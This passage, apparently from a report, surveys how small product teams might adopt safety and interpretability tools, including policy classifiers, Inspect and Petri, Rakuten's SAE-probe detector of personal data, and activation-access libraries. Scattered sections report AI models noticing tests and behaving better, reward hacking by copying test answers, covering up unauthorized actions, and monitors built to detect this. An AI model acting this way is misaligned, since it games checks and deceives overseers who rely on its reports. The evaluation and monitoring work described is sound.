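Custom categories matter to the five because a general list of harms has no rule for when a delivery message may include a street address. Including the address is a leak unless the shopper is the customer. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the company could write its own rule that a reply may include an address only if the shopper has already given the email on the order. The model takes the rule and the conversation as input, reasons about them, and returns a verdict. The company can change the rule by editing a text file, without retraining the model.

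OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives two limitations of the model. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate than it, and it can be too slow and costly to run on everything. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first to decide what its own internal version should examine. The five don't have that many labelled leaks, but they could copy the two-stage design by searching replies for anything shaped like an address and sending only the matches to the guardrail.

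Teams could also keep using a general model as an LLM judge. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 filters from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. The best specialised filters and the best general models both caught 93–96% of harmful content, but the specialised ones were typically about five times as fast. Waibl and colleagues also argue that practitioners have had no reliable basis for choosing, because existing comparisons often come from vendors and omit cost and speed.

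It's hard to find out who runs these models. OpenAI names SafetyKit, ROOST, Tomoro and Discord as early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard. It describes the people involved as trust and safety specialists, whom small applied teams usually lack. Some companies build guardrails from probes, but the documented cases also come from larger organisations.

### Inspect and Petri

Guardrails act on live traffic, but a team can test a model beforehand with Inspect, a free framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024. The *Inspect* documentation divides an evaluation into three parts. A dataset lists inputs with the right answers or grading guidance. A solver gets an output from the model, in the simplest case by sending it the input. A scorer grades the output by comparing text or asking another model.

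The company's 300 conversations with a nosy stranger would fit easily into Inspect. The dataset would hold the conversations, the solver would call the assistant, and the scorer would check for an address. Inspect works with both open-weight models and models behind an API, and it logs every run. A spreadsheet and a short script could do most of this, so the main benefit to the five would be not having to maintain the script.

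AISI reports that Inspect has more than 200 ready-made evaluations and over 240 contributors, in its announcement of a guide to its engineering methods. The users it describes are specialists. METR, which evaluates frontier models, built its own platform on top of Inspect, and other government institutions have adopted it. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the group dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating effort. A small product team has the same reason to use an existing framework, but unlike Apollo, its core work isn't evaluating models.

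Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the process. The tester writes a short description of a scenario. An "auditor" model then holds a long conversation with the model under test, simulating the user and any tools the scenario needs, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. The January 2026 version came with 181 scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports running each scenario with two different auditors and having three judges score every transcript, which produced 1,086 scores per model.

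Many capable models can tell when they are in a test, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's developers rewrote scenarios to be more realistic and added a filter for implausible messages from the auditor. Together, the two changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed signs of noticing the test by a median of 47.3%. Petri 3.0 has an add-on that runs the test with the real instructions and surrounding software of a deployed product. This would suit the furniture company, which needs to know how its own assistant behaves rather than the underlying model in general.

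Most of Petri's scenarios would be less useful to a small product team. Those added in January included collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. The team could write its own scenarios, such as one in which a shopper tries to find out where an ex-partner has moved. But Anthropic, which has since handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, mentions only two specific uses of the tool: its own assessments of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI's tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

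### How product teams test what they build

The best recent evidence on young companies comes from *AlphaEval* (2026), which surveyed AI product companies affiliated with a start-up accelerator. Of the 50 companies invited, 27 answered between December 2025 and January 2026. Accelerators mostly take young companies, so many of these are probably small applied teams. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product. Nine relied solely on inspecting a small set of "golden samples" by hand, and only three had structured test data with an automated pipeline. Seventeen had low confidence in their evaluation.

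van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, describe what such work looks like from the inside. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly through APIs, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Two of these worked in organisations of fewer than five people and four in organisations of 5 to 50. Of the others, six were at organisations of 50 to 500 people and seven at larger ones, so most of the study's evidence does not come from small teams.

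Twelve of the 19 started with "vibe checks", trying the product and judging the results by feel. Some of these checks were methodical. A designer of a creative writing assistant, in an organisation of fewer than five people, ran similar prompts for different characters and marked each result in a huge spreadsheet according to whether it sounded like a real person. A researcher at an education company of 5 to 50 people listed what he liked and disliked in the outputs, then gave the list to a language model to use as criteria for pointing out specific weak passages. He made the final judgement himself.

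Seventeen people collected feedback from users, and 15 consulted experts in the product's field. Thirteen tried automated tests, but nobody ran a full academic benchmark suite. An engineer at a company of 5 to 50 people called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Only three people used LLM judges, and one of those three worked in a small organisation.

van der Maden and colleagues defend the vibe checks. Earlier studies, including one of teams at Microsoft, treated manual testing as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. van der Maden and colleagues think that judgement by feel may be a necessary adaptation to systems whose outputs vary and whose quality is partly a matter of opinion. That is convincing for the voice of a fictional character. It's much less convincing for rare failures. If the furniture assistant leaks an address in 2% of suspicious conversations, someone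 who reads twenty of them has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no leak at all.

### Why results often change nothing

Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One reason is that a result can be valid but vague. A researcher in an organisation of fewer than five had tested a training chatbot on various people, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The team accepted this but couldn't tell from her complaint whether to change the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the flow of the conversation.

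The other reason is that even a precise score rarely shows which part of the system is at fault. A designer of municipal services, in an organisation of 5 to 50 people, complained that a score of 4.6 out of ten is hard to improve if you don't know what caused it. The cause could be the prompt, the model, its settings, the software that retrieves documents, or some combination of these.

Larger organisations had the same problem. At a company with more than 500 people, one interviewee asked what would happen if the product scored 0.5 for "groundedness", which measures how far its answers are based on the customer's documents. The best answer she got was that the team would monitor trends, and nobody would tell her whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score. By this report's definition of adoption, that team had not reached the last step. Another interviewee at a large company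 described teams that learned of problems late and launched anyway.

van der Maden and colleagues recommend deciding, for each component, what is most likely to go wrong, how the team would notice, and what it could then adjust. They also advise changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. They base this on what worked for some interviewees and on related research, but they did not test whether it closes the gap.

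The furniture company can try this with little effort. Its test finds six leaks in 300 conversations. The five team members suspect the instructions, the model and the software that pastes in whole order records. They remove the address field from the records, change nothing else, and run the test again. If the leaks disappear, they have probably found both the cause and the fix, using an alignment tool only to count leaks. A drop from six to three could easily be chance, so they would need a longer test.

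None of the ten practices in the study involves looking inside a model, although the gap is largely that teams don't know why something went wrong. Feature attribution might sometimes help them find the cause, but if the retrieval software picked the wrong document, the fault is outside the model and ordinary logs would show it sooner.

Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, which probably favoured people who already cared about evaluation, and relied on what participants said they did. They report that a five-person start-up and a large enterprise described similar struggles, but they did not systematically compare organisations by size. Still, the accelerator survey found similar weaknesses among young companies about eight months later.

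### The technique and its purpose

Much ordinary product work concerns whether an assistant sounds right or finds the right file. This raises the question of whether DPO still counts as an alignment tool when a team uses it only to make its chatbot friendlier.

There is a good case that tuning an assistant to be friendly counts as alignment, which in the broad sense means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Direct Preference Optimization uses the same formula whatever its preference pairs are about, and Rafailov and colleagues tested it on controlling sentiment, summarization and dialogue. OpenAI likewise suggests that a gaming forum could use gpt-oss-safeguard to find posts about cheating, or a review site could use it to find fake reviews. A team that has learned to use a tool on such problems can later apply it to more serious ones. For example, a team that has already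 tuned its assistant for tone can add a few hundred pairs about privacy with little extra work.

Accuracy can also be a safety matter. An engineer on a healthcare speech product, at an organisation of 50 to 500 people, told van der Maden and colleagues that one wrong word can negate an entire clinical report. The "patronising" chatbot is a similar case, because a tone that only some groups of users find insulting is also a fairness problem.

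The argument against is that safety work is also meant to protect people other than the customer, and ordinary product work gives a team little reason to think about them. User feedback was the most common practice in the study, but the person whose address leaks isn't in the conversation to give any, and the stranger who receives the address may well click "thumbs up". If the company built its preference pairs from those clicks, DPO would train the assistant to leak more.

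The technique can spread without the safety purpose, and to some extent it probably has. TRL is popular and not specific to safety, while Petri's scenarios are about safety and its named users are a frontier lab and a government institute. This is weak evidence, because a small company has no particular reason to announce that it uses Petri, and some small teams surely test for harm with their own scripts. Neither the accelerator survey's published figures nor the interviews show how many do.

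A team's data reveals more about it than its list of software does. The preference pairs, guardrail rules and test conversations show which behaviour the team has tried to prevent. If all 300 of the furniture company's test conversations are about fabrics and delivery dates, the company isn't testing for leaked addresses, even if it runs the tests on Inspect.

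## Probes in products: what successful adaptation looks like

A probe might stop the furniture company's assistant from leaking an address in a live chat, whereas a test set only measures how often it leaks one. At least one company runs probes on its customers' messages, and its experience shows how a research method can become part of a product.

Adaptation here means changing a method to fit new constraints while keeping the checks that show it works. Researchers often train a probe on a tidy set of labelled texts and test it on other texts from the same set. A company's texts are messier and mostly unlabelled, and the company may not have the right to train on them, so it usually has to change the method. It can't trust the probe if those changes remove the only evidence that the probe works.

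Suppose a five-person team trains a probe to detect replies that leak an address, using examples they wrote themselves, and it classifies 98% of live replies correctly. That accuracy doesn't show that the probe works, because if one reply in fifty leaks an address, a probe that never flags anything is also right 98% of the time. The team needs to know what share of real leaks the probe catches, how many harmless replies it flags, and whether a simpler method would do as well.

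### Rakuten's detector of personal data

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the detector in the most detail. Rakuten wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in the messages people send to its AI agents, and filter them out before any further processing. Goodfire's shorter account for prospective customers, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, adds that one aim was to keep this information from outside model providers.

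Rakuten is very different from a small applied team. It dates from 1997 and has more than 44 million monthly users in Japan alone. It also had a specialist vendor, Goodfire. Technical staff from both companies built the detector on Goodfire's platform, in a partnership that began in 2024. The technical write-up has twelve authors, more than twice the furniture company's headcount.

The project is still worth studying in detail, because a smaller company would face several of the same constraints.

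| Constraint | What the team changed | How it checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| It could not train on real customers' data | It trained the probes on examples written by a language model | It tested them on real messages from Rakuten |
| It had to check every message | It read the activations of a small extra model | It compared cost and accuracy with LLM judges |
| Messages came in Japanese and English | It trained the SAE on text in both languages | It compared the probes' performance by language |
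| Missing an item was worse than a false alarm | It made recall, the share of items found, the main measure | It counted both exact and partial finds |

The small extra model is called a sidecar, and here it was Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. It processes the same message as the main model but doesn't answer the customer. The probes use only the sidecar's activations.

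A small team that calls its main model over an API can't see that model's activations, but it can run a sidecar model and probe that instead. The probes also keep working when the main model's owner replaces it with a new version, because the sidecar stays the same. Running a sidecar costs extra, though, while probing the model that already answers customers is nearly free because that model computes the activations anyway.

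### How the two kinds of probe work

Goodfire's team compared probes that read raw activations with probes that read SAE features. Both start by splitting the message into chunks of at most 128 tokens and running each chunk through the sidecar. For a token *t* in a text *x*, the software saves the activation vector at the end of layer *L*:

*h* = *f*⁽ᴸ⁾(*x*, *t*)

A plain activation probe passes this vector directly to a classifier:

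*p* = clf₁(*h*)

An SAE probe first re-expresses the vector as features, then classifies those:

*z* = BatchTopK(*Wh*),  *p* = clf₂(*z*)

In both cases *p* is one of five labels: personal name, address, phone, email or none. *W* is the SAE's encoder, which stays frozen while the probe trains. The main SAE read layer 12 and had 32,768 features, eight times the length of *h*. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so it limits how many features can be active directly instead of through a training penalty. The team discarded the decoder, which rebuilds the original activations, because the probe needs only the features.

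When the sidecar reaches "Rose" in the message "It's Maya Reed, please deliver to 14 Rose Lane," *h* is a list of 4,096 numbers, none of which means much alone. The SAE turns it into a list of 32,768 numbers, nearly all zero. One of the few active entries may respond to street names. The classifier has learned from labelled examples which entries tend to accompany an address, and it labels "Rose" as part of one. The filter can then remove "14 Rose Lane" and leave the rest unchanged.

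The team tried three ordinary classifiers: logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. The last two combine many decision trees. Someone who has built a fraud detector or a sales forecast has probably used at least one of these. Random forests worked best on the SAE features, and XGBoost on the raw activations.

### What the tests found

The team tested on three kinds of data. The first came from the same source as the training examples. The second mixed examples from that source with artificial ones that imitated the format of Rakuten's messages and their balance of personal data. The third was real production data, which varied more in format and length. Testing on all three helps show whether a detector has learned to recognise personal data or only the style of the language model that wrote the training examples.

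The SAE probes held up much better than the plain probes when moved from artificial to real data. They also beat attention probes, a newer design that learns which parts of a text to weigh most heavily, even after the team tried many settings for the attention probes.

Goodfire sums up the SAE probe's performance as an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines recall, *R*, with precision, *P*, the share of alarms that are correct:

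F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Rakuten needed to look at recall separately because detectors with the same F1 can miss very different amounts of personal data. A detector that finds 99% of the personal data, with 93% of its alarms correct, has an F1 of 96%. If those two percentages were swapped, the F1 would be the same, but the detector would miss seven times as much personal data.

When the team instead prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data and write out its answer, F1 was only 51%. The model's activations evidently contain a lot of information that prompting does not bring out. But the probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not, so some of the gap between 51% and the probe's 96% must come from that training. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning the model can also work for this task.

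The probe was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, larger models that did as well when prompted. In the account for prospective customers, the first figure is 15. Few companies would pay for one of the most expensive models to find phone numbers, so the comparison with GPT-5 Mini is more useful. Plain probes on the same sidecar save a similar amount, because most of the saving comes from using a small model and not having it generate text.

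The SAE probe compared least favorably with DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021 that the team fine-tuned on the task in the conventional way, without drawing on interpretability research. DeBERTa did as well as the probe on exact matches, where the detector has to mark precisely the right tokens, and better on partial matches, where marking at least half of an item's tokens is enough. It is also considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

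One possible reason is that DeBERTa reads a text in both directions, while Llama reads from left to right. When Llama reaches "14", it has not yet seen "Rose Lane", so the number could as easily be a quantity of chairs.

Goodfire advises against probes in some contexts, but argues for them because companies often want to detect many things. If a company wants its DeBERTa model to detect medical details as well, it has to either retrain the model and check that it hasn't got worse at finding addresses, or run a second model. If it already has a sidecar, it can train another small probe on the same activations without changing the existing probes. SAE probes also let an engineer look up which features led to an alarm, though Goodfire left the results on this for later work.

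This is a good argument for Rakuten, which has many services and presumably many things it wants to detect, but it's weaker for a company with one problem. If the five only need to find addresses, a fine-tuned DeBERTa would probably work just as well, and it would need less computing power.

Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, so by the five steps of adoption they reached a running product. Neither of Goodfire's accounts reports how much personal data the probes have caught or missed since then. As the vendor, Goodfire also has an obvious interest in the story, although its inclusion of DeBERTa suggests that it wasn't only advertising.

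### Copying the method with five people

The furniture company could build most of this from free components. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, and a general model can write thousands of synthetic chats about orders in an afternoon. The probe could be logistic regression on the raw activations, with no SAE.

An address detector would solve only part of the five-person team's problem, because they would have to combine it with their rule that a shopper must first give the email on the order. The software would also have to hold each reply until the check finished, since the team wants to filter what the assistant writes rather than what the shopper writes.

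They would find the checks harder to copy than the probe. Leaks are rare, so a small company has few real ones to test on. Suppose the five read 2,000 real replies and find ten leaks, and the probe catches all ten. Even a probe that catches only 75% of leaks would get ten out of ten about once in eighteen attempts. Rakuten has millions of users, so it is much less likely to run out of real examples.

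They could add artificial leaks to the test, as Rakuten's middle test set did, and make them look as much like real chats as possible. This would help expose a bad probe, but it can't replace the real messages, because the most dangerous mistakes are on texts nobody thought to imitate. So before the five let the probe block anything, they might run it silently for a month and read what it flags, along with a random sample of what it doesn't.

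### The dispute over SAEs and plain probes

Training an SAE takes much more work than training a probe, so a small team would want to know whether it helps. Rakuten's result was surprising because several groups had recently concluded that SAEs usually don't help.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the most thorough test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran their main experiments on the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B, the model Rakuten used as its sidecar.

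For each task, they recorded the model's activations at the last token of the text and trained plain probes on them with five standard methods. For the SAE probes, they chose the features whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

To make the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a set of methods to choose from, which they called a quiver of arrows. The practitioner picks the method that does best on one set of examples and then scores it on another. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the quiver raised that final score. Using separate examples matters because someone who tries hundreds of SAE probes and reports whichever does best on the final test will find some winners by luck.

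With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a ready-made list of concepts might make up for poor data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer up to nineteen times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

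They also tested eight tasks on data unlike the training data, for example by changing the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Of the probe's eight features, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Removing the features that a language model judged irrelevant improved the probe's performance on the unfamiliar data. So SAE features can help diagnose a faulty probe, although the paper found that simpler methods could give many of the same insights.

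Other evidence on SAEs is mixed. Smith and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind also found that SAE probes coped less well with unfamiliar data, and made SAE research a lower priority as a result. EleutherAI's *attention probes* reports that SAE probes won even less often when attention probes were added to the set of methods in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. But *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE probes beat plain ones when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. It also found that giving the model a prompt about the task before reading its activations was a less expensive way to improve plain probes. This helped most with little training data or unfamiliar texts, which are common problems for small companies.

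### Why the results might differ

Goodfire offers four possible reasons why SAEs helped at Rakuten. Kantamneni and colleagues' paper makes it possible to assess some of them.

One possible explanation is that moving from artificial to real messages is a bigger change than the ones in earlier studies. This is plausible because real customers' messages differ from a language model's imitations in many ways at once, and only eight of the 113 tasks involved unfamiliar data. But nobody has measured the size of these changes on a common scale.

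Another possible explanation is that Goodfire's SAE was narrower. It had eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions, while most earlier work used a ratio of about 32. A wider SAE tends to split one concept into several more specific features, and a probe with few training examples may then rely on the wrong ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width mattered little under ordinary conditions, but they tested on unfamiliar data with a wide SAE, at a ratio of about 37, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

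The tasks also differed. Rakuten's probe labels every token, while the earlier studies mostly classified whole texts. Goodfire describes those studies as taking each feature's highest value across the text, but Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments used only the last token. Neither method labels individual tokens. The difference in tasks might also explain why attention probes did so poorly at Rakuten, since their advantage is in finding the relevant part of a long text, which matters less when a filter labels tokens one by one.

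The last explanation is language, which Goodfire's own experiments partly support. When the test data resembled the training data, SAE probes beat plain ones on Japanese and on the mixture of languages, but not on English alone. Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support Japanese, and training the SAE on Japanese text may have partly compensated for this. A company that works only in English therefore has less reason to expect the same benefit.

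The conflicting results on noisy labels are harder to explain. Goodfire deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal data in the training set and found that SAE probes generally did better than plain ones, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues also corrupted up to half of their labels but found no average gain from SAE probes.

The choice of classifier may account for some of this. Goodfire used random forests for nearly all the probes in that experiment, and each decision in a random forest's trees depends on a single number. That suits SAE features, where a single number may stand for a whole concept. In raw activations, a concept is usually spread over many numbers, which logistic regression can add up in one step. Kantamneni and colleagues used logistic regression for both kinds of probe in their test of noisy labels. This objection is weaker for Goodfire's main comparison,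 which used the best-suited classifier for each kind of probe.

Rakuten's result comes from a single task, and Goodfire's staff don't treat it as a general rule. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to an interview with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, lists personal data among the areas where SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations.

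A small team should probably start with a plain probe, which is the easiest to build and performed best in most of Kantamneni and colleagues' comparisons. If the probe does well on artificial examples but fails on real ones, the team has the same problem Rakuten had, and could try an SAE that someone else has already trained on the same model. Both sides of the dispute agree that probes can be useful and disagree only about whether SAEs improve them.

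### Monitoring the model itself

A sidecar works for Rakuten because whether a message contains personal data, such as a phone number, doesn't depend on which model reads it. But to detect something about the main model's own state, such as whether it is trying to solve a task or only trying to look as though it has, a team has to read that model's activations.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes monitors of this kind. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task, as when a coding agent finds and copies the answers to the tests it is supposed to pass. Goodfire ran three large open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of the runs.

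That range needs careful interpretation. Goodfire's examples of the behaviour include copying a solution from memory, which most customers would call cheating, but also recognising a test and reasoning about its hidden checks, which a customer might not mind if the code works.

To build a detector, the team wrote simple artificial examples of cheating and honest code. It looked for a direction that separated the two by taking the difference between the model's average activations on each set, the same method used to compute steering vectors. The monitor measures how far the model's activations point in that direction as the model works.

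A direction found in this way could reflect something irrelevant, such as the style of the artificial examples. To check for this, the team looked for the passages of ordinary internet text that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and had hidden information in the maps to help it reconstruct the photographs. Both passages are about gaming a measure, though neither resembles the training examples on the surface, so the direction probably tracks something like that concept.

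Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. The evidence shows that the activations contain a usable signal, which is enough for monitoring. The title goes further by claiming that models "know" they are cheating.

A start-up that sells a coding agent could use such a monitor, since passing tests is weak evidence that code works if the agent wrote it to recognise the tests. The start-up would need to run the open-weight model itself, with software that exposes the activations. Goodfire had to modify the inference engine SGLang to extract them, as its *interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains. Most of the uses Goodfire suggests are for people who train models. For example, they could pause a training run when the monitor flags cheating, or find and fix the faulty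 or impossible tasks that encourage it.

### The labs change direction

Frontier labs have also been turning to such tools. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now picks problems that matter for making AI go well and measures its progress on them directly.

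Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar announcement a year later (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team's main aim used to be to fully understand how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

This is partly because a model's written reasoning may be getting less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

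A tool that has to work on live traffic within 18 months is more likely to suit a product than a complete theory of a neural network, although neither lab changed course to help furniture retailers. The five could use a probe on every reply, while a circuit would cover only the prompts they had studied.

People who know little about a model's internals can also check a probe. A team that can recognise a leaked address can label some replies and count the probe's mistakes. Checking a circuit requires someone who can judge whether an experiment on the model's components was sound.

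Research that depends on a model's training data is the hardest for small applied teams to adapt. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, describes how Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in the Olmo model to individual examples in its preference data. Preference training had improved the model's general abilities but had also made it more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire found some of the response pairs responsible, in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one didn't. The method also revealed changes that nobody would have thought to test for, such as the model becoming more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

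Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes Olmo's preference data, intermediate versions and training recipes. Most open-weight models come without these, so a company that downloads one can't trace the model's behavior in the same way. It can still inspect any preference pairs it adds itself. With only a few hundred pairs, the five could read them all.

### Reading activations as text

Tools that translate activations into words are easy to share because their output needs little explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one that writes descriptions. Anthropic used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model appeared to treat a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers released the code and trained versions for popular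 open-weight models.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is simpler and gives single words. It estimates how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the words the model writes later. Averaging these estimates over many positions produces one matrix per layer, and that matrix turns any activation vector into a ranked list of words.

Anthropic's researchers introduced the method in 2026, and Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, has since applied it to Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-9B. In one experiment, Fireworks asked Kimi to copy out a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The model wrote only the sentence, but words such as "lemon" and "orange" ranked in the lens's top ten at eight of the ten positions. When Fireworks asked it to think about 3² − 2, numbers and words such as "answer" appeared instead, with no citrus words.

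That comparison was well designed because the visible text was identical and only the instruction changed. Some of the other tests are less informative. Fireworks AI drew up 20 lists of relevant words and counted a list as found if any of its words reached the top ten at any position and layer it sampled. The company found all 20 on Kimi, but it had chosen the lists by looking at Kimi's results. It then ran a fairer test by applying the same lists to Qwen, and found 19. Even so, this rule gives each list many chances to match, and the company doesn't report how often a list of unrelated words would match.

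When Kimi worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42. Qwen's lens could not show them because Qwen splits each of those numbers into two tokens and the lens shows only one token at a time. A user who didn't know this might conclude that Qwen skips the intermediate steps.

Fireworks AI used about 592 GPU-hours to fit the lens to Kimi, with only 14 short passages. Small teams may not have to repeat this fitting for every model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest estimates. They have released the code, some fitted lenses and an online demonstration, and they ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

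Text read-outs are easier to adopt than to check. Anyone can count the errors of a probe for addresses, because it is either right or wrong about each reply, but nobody has a list of correct answers for what a model was representing halfway through a sentence. Lindsey reports that Anthropic, which has many specialists and full access to its own models, now bases some of its production monitors on text read-outs but doesn't yet consider the read-outs reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

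None of the organisations that built or deployed these tools is a small applied team. Rakuten came closest to an ordinary customer, but it had a vendor whose engineers do the work, and such engagements can easily cost seven figures, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. A five-person company would have to rely on what others release and on checks it can run itself.

The most practical way to check a read-out is to treat it as a source of guesses and test them. Suppose the five run an open-weight model and the lens shows "confirm" and "delivery" just before the model gives out an address. That would point them to the forgotten instruction about delivery details, which they could delete before rerunning the 300 test conversations. If the leaks stop, it no longer matters much whether the lens was right about what the model was representing.

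## Access and compute: what it takes to look inside a model

The five can follow up a hint from a lens only if they can read the model's activations and afford the hardware to compute them. These barriers are separate: buying GPUs doesn't give a team access to activations behind a closed API, and a team that downloads an open-weight model still needs hardware to run it.

### What a closed API hides

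If the furniture company's assistant runs on a closed model, the five can't use probes, SAEs, steering, circuit analysis or gradient-based attribution on the model that writes the replies. A sidecar like Rakuten's could detect an address in a reply, but it couldn't show why the closed model put it there.

Providers could allow more access than this without releasing their weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an academic service, already lets researchers remotely examine and change every step of a large open-weight model's computation, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a proposal built around the same software, describes an interface that would let application developers probe and customise a large model while it stays on its owner's machines. The remaining obstacle is mostly the owners' willingness, and they have a commercial reason to refuse because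 activations help competitors copy a model. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the manual page for a feature that saves activations, lists this kind of copying, known as distillation, among the feature's uses.

Open-weight models are the practical choice for looking inside a model, and small companies now have many to choose from. In the second half of 2026, the inference engine vLLM announced same-day support for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo, according to its *All Posts*. But a start-up can see a model's internals only if it runs the model itself or rents it from a host that exposes them. Good figures on how many start-ups do either are hard to find, but the product builders whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in early 2025 mostly used APIs.

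A team that stays with a closed model can still use an open one to investigate a problem. The five could feed their leaking prompts to an open-weight model and see whether it leaks too. If it does, they can look for the cause there, then try the resulting fix on the closed model and rerun their 300 test conversations. The two models might leak for different reasons, in which case the fix would probably fail those tests.

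### TransformerLens, nnsight and nnterp

Once a small team has the weights, it needs software that exposes the activations. Most open-weight models run in Hugging Face's Transformers library, where each model family has its own code and its own names for its components.

TransformerLens rewrites each model in a common form, so that the output of layer 12 has the same name in every model. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, notes that somebody has to write an adaptation for every new architecture, and that the rewritten model may produce slightly different numbers from the original. Small differences may not matter to somebody exploring how a model works. They matter more to a team that trains a probe on the rewritten model and then uses it on the original, because the probe could classify replies near its threshold differently.

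nnsight leaves the original model in place. As Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain, it extends PyTorch, the standard machine learning software, with deferred remote execution. The user writes down what to read or change, and nnsight carries out those instructions later, when the model runs, on the same machine or a distant one. The numbers match the original because the code is the original. However, the user has to know that the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama.

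Changes that Hugging Face makes to its Transformers library also affect nnsight users. In version 4.54, the layers of Qwen and Llama models began returning their activations directly instead of as the first item in a tuple. Code that took the first item had been getting the activations for every text in the batch. After the update, the same code could get only the first text's activations, without raising an error. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

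Dumas's library, nnterp, is a thin layer on top of nnsight that gives a model's parts the same names across architectures without rewriting the model. `model.layers_output[5]` means the same thing in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, and the library covers more than 50 model variants. When it loads a model, it also runs tests, such as whether each layer's output has the expected shape and whether changing an activation changes the result. These tests caught the 4.54 problem on the first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks rather than guarantees, and subtle bugs can still get through.

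The five could sensibly start with nnterp if it supports their model. All three libraries suit experiments on a few hundred texts, but companies that run their own models usually serve customers with an inference engine.

### Why fast engines hide activations

Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang keep the GPU as busy as possible, and most of the techniques they use to do this make activations harder to read. Goodfire ran into this problem when it collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

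Suppose three shoppers write at the same moment. The engine joins their messages into one long row of tokens and processes them together. The activations come out as one unlabeled block, so the team's software has to work out where each shopper's tokens begin. If one shopper has a very long order history, the engine may split it into chunks and process them at different times, and the software then has to reassemble the activations. A large model is also spread over several GPUs, so a reading taken at the wrong point contains only part of each activation.

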